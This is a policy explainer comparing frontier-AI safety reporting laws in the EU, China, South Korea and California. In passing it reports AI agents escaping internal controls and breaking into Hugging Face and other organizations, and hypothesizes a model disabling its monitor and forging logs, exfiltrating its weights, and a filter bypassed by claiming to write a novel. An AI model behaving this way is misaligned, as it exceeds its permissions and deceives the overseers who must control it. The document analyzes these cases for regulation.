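# What frontier AI developers must tell governments about safety

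## What do AI developers know that governments do not, and how can law make them tell?

Frontier models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They learn from large and varied data and can write software, answer questions, analyze documents or operate other programs. Officials and researchers fear that such models could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks on their own, or escape the control of the companies that run them. Since 2024 the European Union and three American states have passed laws that require the companies to report some of what they learn about these dangers. Governments still learn much else only if a company volunteers it.

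Only a few firms, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, have the computing power, expertise and money to keep making models more capable, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Developers build a model by running data through it while software adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Engineers don't program the model's abilities directly, so the developer has to test the model to find out what it can do. Wei and Heim (2025) point out in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that new abilities can turn up after release.

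### Why the developer knows first

Most testing of a frontier model happens inside the company that developed it. Before a release, staff and hired testers ask the model for weapons instructions, have it attack practice computer networks and look for signs that it deceives them. The company keeps the results on its own servers. To get the same information, an outsider would need the model, the tests and a lot of computing time.

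The company's employees also tend to be the first to use a new model. Engineers may use it to write code or run experiments before any customer has access, and the company may never release it. The American state laws call this internal use. While a model is used only internally, there are no customers to report problems and no independent researchers to test it, so a government must rely almost entirely on what the company says.

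After release, the advantage lies in the logs. When customers reach a model through the developer's own service, the developer can keep a record of what they asked and what the model did. One customer sees one conversation; the developer can search all of them for, say, a run of attempts to get malicious code out of the model. (This works only for models that stay on the developer's machines. Meta and some others have published the weights of their models, and once people run a model on their own computers, nobody holds the full logs.)

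Developers miss some of the harms their models cause. Wei and Heim argue that knowledge of AI harms may be scattered among users, victims and the businesses that build products on a model, much as doctors and farm workers see pesticide injuries that the manufacturer does not. Outside researchers have also identified AI incidents that the developer had not announced. But usually only the developer sees what happens before a model is released.

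In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) call the result an "inherent information deficit between industry and government". Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, so this is partly the view of the side that holds the information. They illustrate the deficit's effects with the EU's AI Act. Its drafters had not anticipated the technology's most important branch, foundation models (the broad family that includes frontier models), and early drafts contained nothing on them.

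### Four kinds of safety finding

A safety finding is anything a developer learns that bears on how dangerous a model is. Kolt and colleagues listed what developers could usefully report, including evaluation results, evidence of dangerous abilities, accidents, near misses and failures of a company's own procedures. For reporting law, the safety items on that list fall into four categories: test results, risk assessments, safeguard failures and incidents.

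A test result records what a model did when someone deliberately tested it. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. Such a result matters to people who defend those systems, and to people who want to attack them, even if no one has been harmed. According to CSIS, the news prompted the White House to consider, for the first time under the Trump administration, some form of government review before the most capable models are released.

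A risk assessment uses such results to judge how likely serious harm is, given what the model can do, who will have it and what protections are in place. For instance, a company might conclude that its own engineers can safely use a new model because the model is not skilled enough to switch off the software that monitors it. Two companies could reach opposite conclusions from the same test scores, so an official who receives only the conclusion learns much less than one who also receives the scores.

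A safeguard failure is a protection that turns out not to work. Suppose a tester finds that a filter meant to block questions about nerve agents lets them through whenever the user claims to be writing a novel. Every assessment that relied on the filter is now wrong, even though the model's capabilities have not changed. Findings like this are awkward to publish because, until the developer repairs the filter, describing the flaw also tells people how to exploit it.

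Developers also know about incidents, which Wei and Heim define as events that caused harm or could have. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Merken and Scarcella describe the incident in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (2026), a Reuters explainer.

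The Hugging Face case began as a safeguard failure and then became a break-in, and much of the argument over reporting law concerns the point where one turns into the other. Wei and Heim describe a sequence that starts with a hazard, which is a flaw in the system. The flaw then meets an environment where it can do damage, which they call a situation. The result is either a harm event or a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If someone at OpenAI had cut the agents' connection just before they got into Hugging Face, the company would have had a near miss. Other developers could have learned almost the same lesson from it, but there would have been no victim to ask questions.

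### Four legal tools

Legislators have four main ways to obtain these findings, and a hypothetical case helps show how they differ. A developer's testers discover that an unreleased model can coach a beginner through making a biological weapon. The company keeps the model for internal use and tells no one about the discovery, and no harm results.

Under an event-triggered reporting duty, a company must notify a specific office within a set number of hours or days if a defined kind of event occurs. No other reporting duty works as fast, and officials may hear of an emergency while they can still do something about it. But the duty covers only the events that meet its definition. US securities rules, for example, require a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident once it decides that the incident is material to investors, regardless of the danger to anyone else. If the definition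 requires actual harm, it excludes near misses and most test results.

The imaginary developer has had no event, so it has nothing to report. Merken and Scarcella reach much the same view of real companies in the United States, which may have no clear obligation to tell the public about alarming behavior they discover in testing. The company is also the first to judge whether what it saw fits the definition, and incidents that it does not detect, or that it classifies as something milder, go unreported.

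Periodic or pre-release risk reports require a company to describe, every few months or with each new model, which risks it assessed and what it concluded. They are well suited to test results and risk assessments because the weapons finding has a real chance of reaching a government before the harm occurs. They are slow, however, since a finding made the day after one report can wait for the next.

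The developer also writes the report. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), for instance, the state receives a summary of the company's assessments of internal use, and it cannot easily tell what the company left out. The summary also cannot include results from tests the company never ran. Reporting duties triggered by a model's release don't cover models kept in-house, like the imaginary developer's.

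A ban on false statements applies to whatever a company says, whether voluntarily or because another rule requires it. The ban does not itself require disclosure, so the imaginary developer could stay silent without breaking it. If its chief executive told a reporter that tests had found no weapons risk, a prosecutor might have a case, provided that someone could get the test records to prove it. These bans are probably most useful for backing up the other tools, because a duty to file a risk report achieves little if the company can lie in it.

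Government access means officials, or testers who work for them, examine the model or the company's records themselves. Kolt and colleagues compare it with the powers of aviation regulators, who can inspect new aircraft technology, and of financial regulators, who get a privileged look at new products. A government tester might find the weapons ability without the company's help, or find something the company's staff had missed.

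What officials learn depends on what they get access to. Testers can find out what a model is able to do, but someone has to read the company's logs to find out what it did on the company's network. A test also shows only how one version of a model behaved under the conditions the tester tried. Kolt and colleagues want the agency that receives access to have secure systems, technical skill, the legal authority to act and enough independence to act impartially. They describe this combination as a new "muscle" that governments still have to develop. In the United States and Britain, the testing of frontier models depends on agreements with companies, so a company that is worried about what testers might find can decline.

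Two other arrangements, found in some of the laws, support these four. Whistleblower protections shield an employee who reports a finding the company has withheld. Independent audits, which Illinois will require of the largest developers, give an outside firm access to the company's unredacted documents. But an auditor who checks whether a company followed its own procedures may not check whether the model is safe.

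A government can receive a finding without the public hearing of it. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, for example, links to a portal where developers file their reports to the state in confidence. California's legislators justified the secrecy by saying that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That argument is strong when a safeguard has not been repaired. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the report was honest or whether the government acted on it.

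Wei and Heim describe a related conflict between using reports to help an industry learn from its mistakes and using them to help a regulator hold companies to account. Few reporting systems do both well, because people volunteer little to an agency that may fine them for what they disclose. Wei and Heim think a country that wants both may need two separate channels.

### Who has to report, and to whom

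The laws identify frontier developers partly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which a company can calculate before anyone knows what the model can do. The American state laws apply above 10^26 operations, while the EU presumes systemic risk, its term for the dangers of the most capable models, above 10^25. The states reserve the heavier duties for a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Compute and revenue are both rough measures of danger, and a small but efficient model could be hazardous and still fall below the compute threshold.

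The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) copy California's definitions nearly word for word. Only California's law is in force. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect at the start of 2027 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It also takes effect at the start of 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), but some of its most important duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

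The table gives the European, American and British regimes as of December 6, 2026.

| Regime | Who is covered | Who receives reports or access | Binding? | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office of the European Commission | Yes | August 2, 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Yes | January 1, 2026 |
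| New York RAISE Act | As in California | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | Yes | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General | Yes | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 |
| US federal framework for access before release | Companies that choose to take part | Federal government | No | June 2026 |
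| Testing agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | CAISI | No | Already in place |
| Testing by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Companies that agree to it | UK AISI | No | Already in place |

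## What must developers report in the European Union, China and South Korea?

The European Union applies all four legal tools to the developers of the most capable models. These developers must report serious incidents, and most of them have agreed to give the AI Office a long report on each model around its release. Since August 2026, the AI Office has also been able to demand documents, test the models itself and fine a company that gives it misleading answers. China and South Korea have narrower rules.

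The EU's AI Act is binding, but its passages on reporting are short. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act.

### Serious incidents

The reporting duty is in one clause of the Act's *Article 55*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, republishes. A provider (roughly, a company that develops a model and puts it on the market) must track and document serious incidents and report the relevant information, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities "without undue delay". The clause sets no deadline in hours or days. Article 55 also requires providers to test their models, reduce systemic risks and keep the models secure, but incidents are the only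 item on its list that they must report unprompted.

The definition of a serious incident is in *Article 3*, point 49, in the European Commission's official text. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
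- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" broadens the definition. If someone poisons a neighbor by following a chatbot's instructions, the death is probably a serious incident even though the chatbot only supplied text. The definition is narrow in other respects. The harm must already have happened, which excludes near misses and alarming test results. Disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible as well as serious, so a blackout that engineers end after six hours may not qualify unless it also injures someone or destroys something.

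The list does not include cyberattacks. If thieves copy a model's weights and do nothing with them for a year, it is hard to say which of the four harms has occurred. Serious harm to property is the closest match, but the owner still has its copy. The Code of Practice addresses this by setting a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. However, the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority where the two conflict, so a company could argue, though perhaps not very convincingly, that it need not report such a theft.

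### Deadlines and contents

The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute also republishes, turns "without undue delay" into days. A company that has signed the chapter agrees to send its first report within these limits:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
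| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying its own weights out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. If investigators took a month to discover that the people who attacked a hospital had used a particular model, the developer's five days would start only once it learned of this. The company can't wait for proof that the model caused the harm, because a reasonably likely suspicion is enough. The chapter also allows late reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it doesn't define.

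The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its involvement. It also covers what the company has done or plans to do, and any recommendations for the authorities. The root-cause analysis, which can come later, is the most useful part to other developers because it describes the inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed. The company must also add any connected patterns found in its monitoring, such as data on near misses.

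The company updates its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then submits a final report within 60 days. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to deal with the related systemic risks. The company is the first to judge whether it has done that, so a dispute over an unfinished repair could also affect when the final report is due. Signatories keep their records for at least five years.

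On November 4, 2025, the Commission published a form for serious incident reports. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025) states that the form's fields follow the Code's list and that providers can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. The Commission wanted reports to be consistent and transparent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the form has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

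Neither the Code nor the Commission treats a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That may make companies more willing to report, but it isn't a safe harbor, because nobody has promised lower fines for prompt reporting. act legal also wonders whether the no-admission principle will hold in practice.

### What the AI Office gets before anything goes wrong

A developer's first contact with the AI Office should come while a model is still in training, or even earlier. Under *Article 52* of the Commission's text, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets this condition if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Companies plan large training runs well in advance and know roughly how much computing they will use, so the notice can be due before the model exists.

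The notice only has to contain the information that shows the model meets the condition, which for most models means a figure for compute. The provider can attach an argument that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, which the Commission can accept or reject. If the provider doesn't send a notice, the Commission can still designate the model as one with systemic risk. The Commission must also publish a current list of these models.

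The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better measure. Officials would learn very little from each additional notice if hundreds of models required one.

Signatories must disclose much more in the model report, which the Code requires before they put a model on the EU market. The company explains why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgment would no longer hold. It provides all the test results that bear on those risks, describes how it ran the tests, and includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An official can use the samples to check whether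 a model scored low because it can't do the task or because the testers didn't try hard enough to get it to. The company also describes its safeguards and their limitations, attaches any available reports from outside evaluators, and outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The report also has to cover changes that make risks harder to manage in general. One of the chapter's examples is a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read. This change would not harm customers or directly cause an incident, but it matters a great deal to anyone who relies on that reasoning to catch misbehavior.

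Companies give the AI Office the full report, redacted only where national security law requires it. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company can remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken its safeguards. Under Article 55, the Act's confidentiality rules also cover what the AI Office receives.

A company doesn't need the AI Office to approve its model report before it releases the model. It only has to provide the report by the time of release, and if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the full version can follow up to 15 business days later. In that case, an interim report covers the reasons for going ahead and any material changes to the risks, but the detailed test results may reach officials three weeks after the public gets the model. The model report therefore helps the AI Office find out what a company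 knew, but gives it little time to object before a release.

A signatory must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds, and the chapter gives near misses as an example of such grounds. It must send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally. For its most capable models, a signatory must also update the report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, the company will release a stronger one in less than a month, or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

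This means near misses can still reach the AI Office, even though the definition of a serious incident excludes them. The process is slow, because the chapter allows a "reasonable amount of time" to finish an update. The company also decides whether a near miss was bad enough to undermine its earlier reasoning.

### Companies that signed, and companies that did not

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety chapter. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta had announced before the first signatures that it would not sign. Neither Meta nor any of the big Chinese laboratories is on the list.

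A company that doesn't sign the Code still has every duty in Article 55. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of complying, and the Commission judges whether they are good enough. It must report serious incidents "without undue delay" rather than within the Code's deadlines of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days, and it doesn't have to submit a model report in the Code's form. Officials will probably compare its practices with those of the signatories.

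Signing the Code has a practical advantage. The European Commission (2025) told the companies it invited to sign that, for signatories, it would focus enforcement on whether they follow the Code. Companies that do not sign have to work out their own method of compliance and defend it.

### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The duties on providers have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Companies that released a model before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to make it comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

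Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers that officials are meant to use in order of severity. The first, under Article 91, lets the Commission require a provider to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to assess whether it complies. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. This power is much broader than the duty to report incidents because it can cover test results, failed safeguards and near misses, but officials have to know enough to ask for them.

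If the answers are insufficient, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model. The office first consults the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can bring in independent experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

*Article 93* lets the Commission request that a company reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission can also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties of all general-purpose providers, but the article omits Article 55, which requires incident reporting. The Commission would probably have to enforce that duty through fines instead.

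Under *Article 101*, those fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. The 3% limit applies when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Wilson Sonsini reports that the AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool, with formal powers in reserve. But the Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after those powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On September 11, a Commission spokesman told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

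In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face breach and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), adds that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". It isn't clear whether the requests were the August letters or a later round.

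By early December the Commission had apparently done no more than ask questions. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission's dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic that way. The Commission may also be short of staff. In 2025 the chairs of the safety chapter supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, and wrote that the existing staff constantly had urgent deadlines.

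The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, left all of this in place. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems and banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content showing people without their consent. The bans have applied since December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

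### Models that never leave the company

Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic have had to answer questions about. The answer depends largely on how the Act treats a model before its release.

The argument that the rules don't cover unreleased models rests on definitions. Article 3's definition of "general-purpose AI model" excludes any model used for research, development or prototyping before it is on the market. A provider is a company that puts a model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU. A legal commentary by Zhang Ying on the Chinese site Huxiu, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), concludes from these definitions that testing, documentation and incident reporting may all become duties only at release. Under this reading, the rules would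 not cover an agent that escaped from an internal test, however much damage it did.

But several passages suggest that the duties also apply before a model is released. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. Recital 115, in the Commission's text, describes a duty to report when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. Recital 97 exempts models used for purely internal processes, under certain conditions, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Signatories to the Code have also accepted that risk management covers a model's whole life, including the period before release.

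Recitals help courts interpret a law, but they can't create a duty that its articles leave out. The argument that the law covers a model is therefore strongest when the company has already released some version of it, because the Code generally treats different versions as one model. The argument is weakest when the company never releases any version. Models that engineers use every day to write software fall between the two. That use looks like ordinary business rather than research or prototyping, so the exclusion may not apply, but it's hard to call the company a "provider" of something it has never offered to anyone. The Court of Justice has not settled the question.

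Under these rules, the imaginary developer with the unreleased bioweapons-capable model has no serious incident to report and owes no model report yet. It may owe a notice about compute, but the notice wouldn't cover bioweapons. If it releases the model a year later as a signatory, its report must describe how it has used the model, including to build or monitor other models. Until then, the AI Office would most likely learn about the internal use from an employee. The office runs a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers.

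### The separate rule for high-risk systems

*Article 73* uses the same definition of a serious incident as Article 55, but it covers high-risk AI systems, meaning products for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit or medical care. Reports go to authorities in the member state where the incident occurred. The general limit is 15 days, with 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law. Article 73 sets no separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches.

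Suppose a hospital's triage software runs on a frontier model and sends a dying patient home. The software's maker would report under Article 73. The model's developer would report to the AI Office under Article 55 if the model had contributed to the error. A company that made both could have to file both reports. Article 73 also requires the software's maker to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. Article 55 has no such rule, even though a developer can change a model on its own servers within hours.

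The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 expressly leaves Article 55 aside, so its examples don't settle what a model developer must report. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but it has little practical effect for now because the Omnibus postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### China and South Korea

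China's main incident-reporting rules concern cybersecurity, and they cover AI companies as network operators. The Cyberspace Administration of China's measures on reporting national cybersecurity incidents took effect on November 1, 2025. Operators must report incidents above a set level of severity within one hour if critical information infrastructure is affected, and within four hours in most other cases. They must then submit a fuller account of the causes, damage and response within 30 days of dealing with the incident. These deadlines are far shorter than Europe's, but they apply to harm to networks, systems and data, so a chatbot that gave someone a workable recipe for nerve gas would not trigger them.

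A different rule, China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI, might apply to the chatbot. It requires a company that discovers illegal content in its service to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Illegal content is a broad category in China and includes political speech, so the rule serves censorship as well as safety. It doesn't apply to companies that develop or use generative AI, including internally, without offering it to the public in China.

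South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, is closer to the European model. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose training compute passes a threshold. A government decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as in the American state laws and ten times the EU's, and adds further criteria. Companies with covered systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must then submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

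So the Korean ministry receives an account of how a company manages risk, but the Act sets no deadline for reporting a particular accident to it. A company that defies an order to correct a violation faces a small fine of up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any.

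## What must developers report to California under SB 53?

California also relies on developers to report their own safety incidents, but it requires much less than the EU does. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report four kinds of critical safety incident to Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. Three of the four count only if someone has died or been hurt, or if the damage is enormous. Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. The law gives Cal OES no power to test a model or to demand the records behind a report.

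Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The year before, he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models promptly and to undergo outside audits every year (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), but SB 53 requires neither.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

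The definitions are in section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the whole act.

**Stolen or altered weights.** A developer must report an incident in which someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorization and death or bodily injury results. A single minor injury is enough. Theft alone isn't reportable under this category, so if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have nothing to report until someone was hurt as a result. The developer might never learn of the injury, because it can't see what happens on the thief's computers. A company that has signed the EU's Code would have to report the same theft within five days.

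**Harm from a catastrophic risk.** The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
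- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, lists the exceptions. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information people could find elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from the model combined with other software when the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage.

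The statute covers "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", but it isn't clear whether the harm itself has to be catastrophic. If a terrorist used a model's expert advice to release nerve gas in a crowded station and killed three people, those deaths could count because the attack might have killed hundreds. But the developer could argue that a risk of more than 50 casualties has not materialized when there were only three. Either way, this category applies only if someone has been harmed.

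**Loss of control.** A developer must report a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The act doesn't define loss of control, but an agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into other companies' servers would surely qualify. The break-ins would be a critical safety incident of this kind only if they killed or injured someone. Property damage doesn't count in this category, and it counts in the catastrophic-risk category only on a scale of $1 billion. The state said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

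**Deception of the developer** is the only category that requires no victim. It covers a frontier model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

Suppose a company's engineers use a model to maintain its software, and the model switches off its monitor and forges log entries to hide this. The company must report the episode if it shows enough added risk. It might not have to if the model switched off the monitor openly, because the model may not have deceived anyone, or if the model lied only to a customer, because it would not have deceived its developer. If testers had set up the situation to see whether the model would forge the logs, the exception for evaluations would apply. That exception is sensible,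 because companies would have a reason to test less if they had to report every test that caught deception. It is also fairly narrow, and doesn't cover a model that tricks its monitor during a test of programming skill, because that test isn't designed to elicit deception.

The condition about increased risk is harder to apply because the statute gives no baseline. One company might treat the forged logs as a bug that the next round of training will fix. Another might conclude that the model will hide more important things when it can. Both could be sincere, but only the second would think it had to file a report. Near misses can reach Cal OES only through this category, so the law's value as an early warning depends heavily on how a few companies interpret the increased-risk condition.

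None of the categories covers an alarming test result by itself, so the hypothetical developer whose model could help someone make a bioweapon has not had a critical safety incident under SB 53.

### Deadlines and contents of a report

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. Which authority is appropriate depends on the incident, and it need not be Cal OES.

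The 24-hour rule applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger, but most incidents count as "critical" only after an injury. If someone were using stolen weights to attack a hospital's ventilators and no patient had yet been harmed, the danger would be imminent, but the theft might not meet the definition. A sensible company would call the police anyway. Courts must also construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, so a judge might not accept the company's literal reading as an excuse for not reporting.

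The reporting rules are in section 22757.13, which the legal site Counsel Stack republishes. Cal OES must provide a way to report that includes four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model

A developer could satisfy this list in a few sentences. The list doesn't include the cause, the number of victims, the safeguard that failed or what the company has done since. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to. A company that has signed the EU's Code could have to give the EU a detailed investigation of an event but give California only a paragraph about it.

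Members of the public can also file reports, which could help when the victim of an AI agent's break-in notices the attack before the developer does. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. The statute also encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents with models below the 10^26 threshold.

### Summaries of the risks from internal use

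Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, even if no incident has occurred. They must do this every three months unless they specify "another reasonable schedule" and tell Cal OES about it in writing. The statute doesn't require the office to approve that schedule.

The reporting duty covers only assessments that the company has made. The company can't simply skip them, because it must follow its own safety framework, which must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. In practice, the assessments the state receives are about as frequent and thorough as the company has promised.

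The statute also doesn't specify what a summary should contain. Cal OES might receive 20 pages of test scores or a paragraph stating that the risk is low. Only large frontier developers must submit summaries, but suppose the developer with the bioweapons-capable model is one of them. It might conclude that the risk from internal use is small because only 300 vetted engineers can use the model and it logs their conversations. Its summary could state that conclusion without explaining what the model can do. If the omission made the summary misleading, the developer might violate the act's ban on materially false or misleading statements.

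Cal OES must restrict access to these documents to staff with a specific need to know. The act requires the office to review incident reports but doesn't say what it should do with the summaries, and doesn't expressly allow it to ask follow-up questions. Even so, a government can learn from these documents about models that no customer has used. The EU's model reports are due around the time of release, whereas a model that a Californian company keeps in-house for a year could appear in four quarterly summaries.

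### What the public can read

A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must cover the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply at each threshold, and how the company reviews both before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house. It must also describe the company's use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased weights, its response to critical safety incidents and its internal governance. The company must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

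A company can therefore lawfully weaken its framework as long as it announces the change and gives a reason. The law sets no minimum for what goes into the document. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis of the bill, developers only have to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that companies need only "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

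The other public document is the transparency report, which developers must publish before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers only have to give their website, a way to contact them, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their frameworks. Both kinds of developer can include this information in the system card, the technical document that companies often publish with a model.

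These reports give the public only a summary of test results, and only at release. The act's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to someone else mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a company can share a model with outside testers for months without publishing a report.

Developers may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full text for five years. Redaction makes sense when the text describes a flawed safeguard that the developer hasn't repaired yet. But a company could use the same grounds to remove an embarrassing result, and readers could judge that decision only by the company's explanation. The act gives Cal OES no right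 to inspect the full text, so keeping it is mainly useful to an investigator or a court.

### Who else can see what the state receives

California's Public Records Act normally lets anyone request government documents, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, reports on internal-use assessments and whistleblower reports. Cal OES would probably refuse a journalist's request for a developer's incident report.

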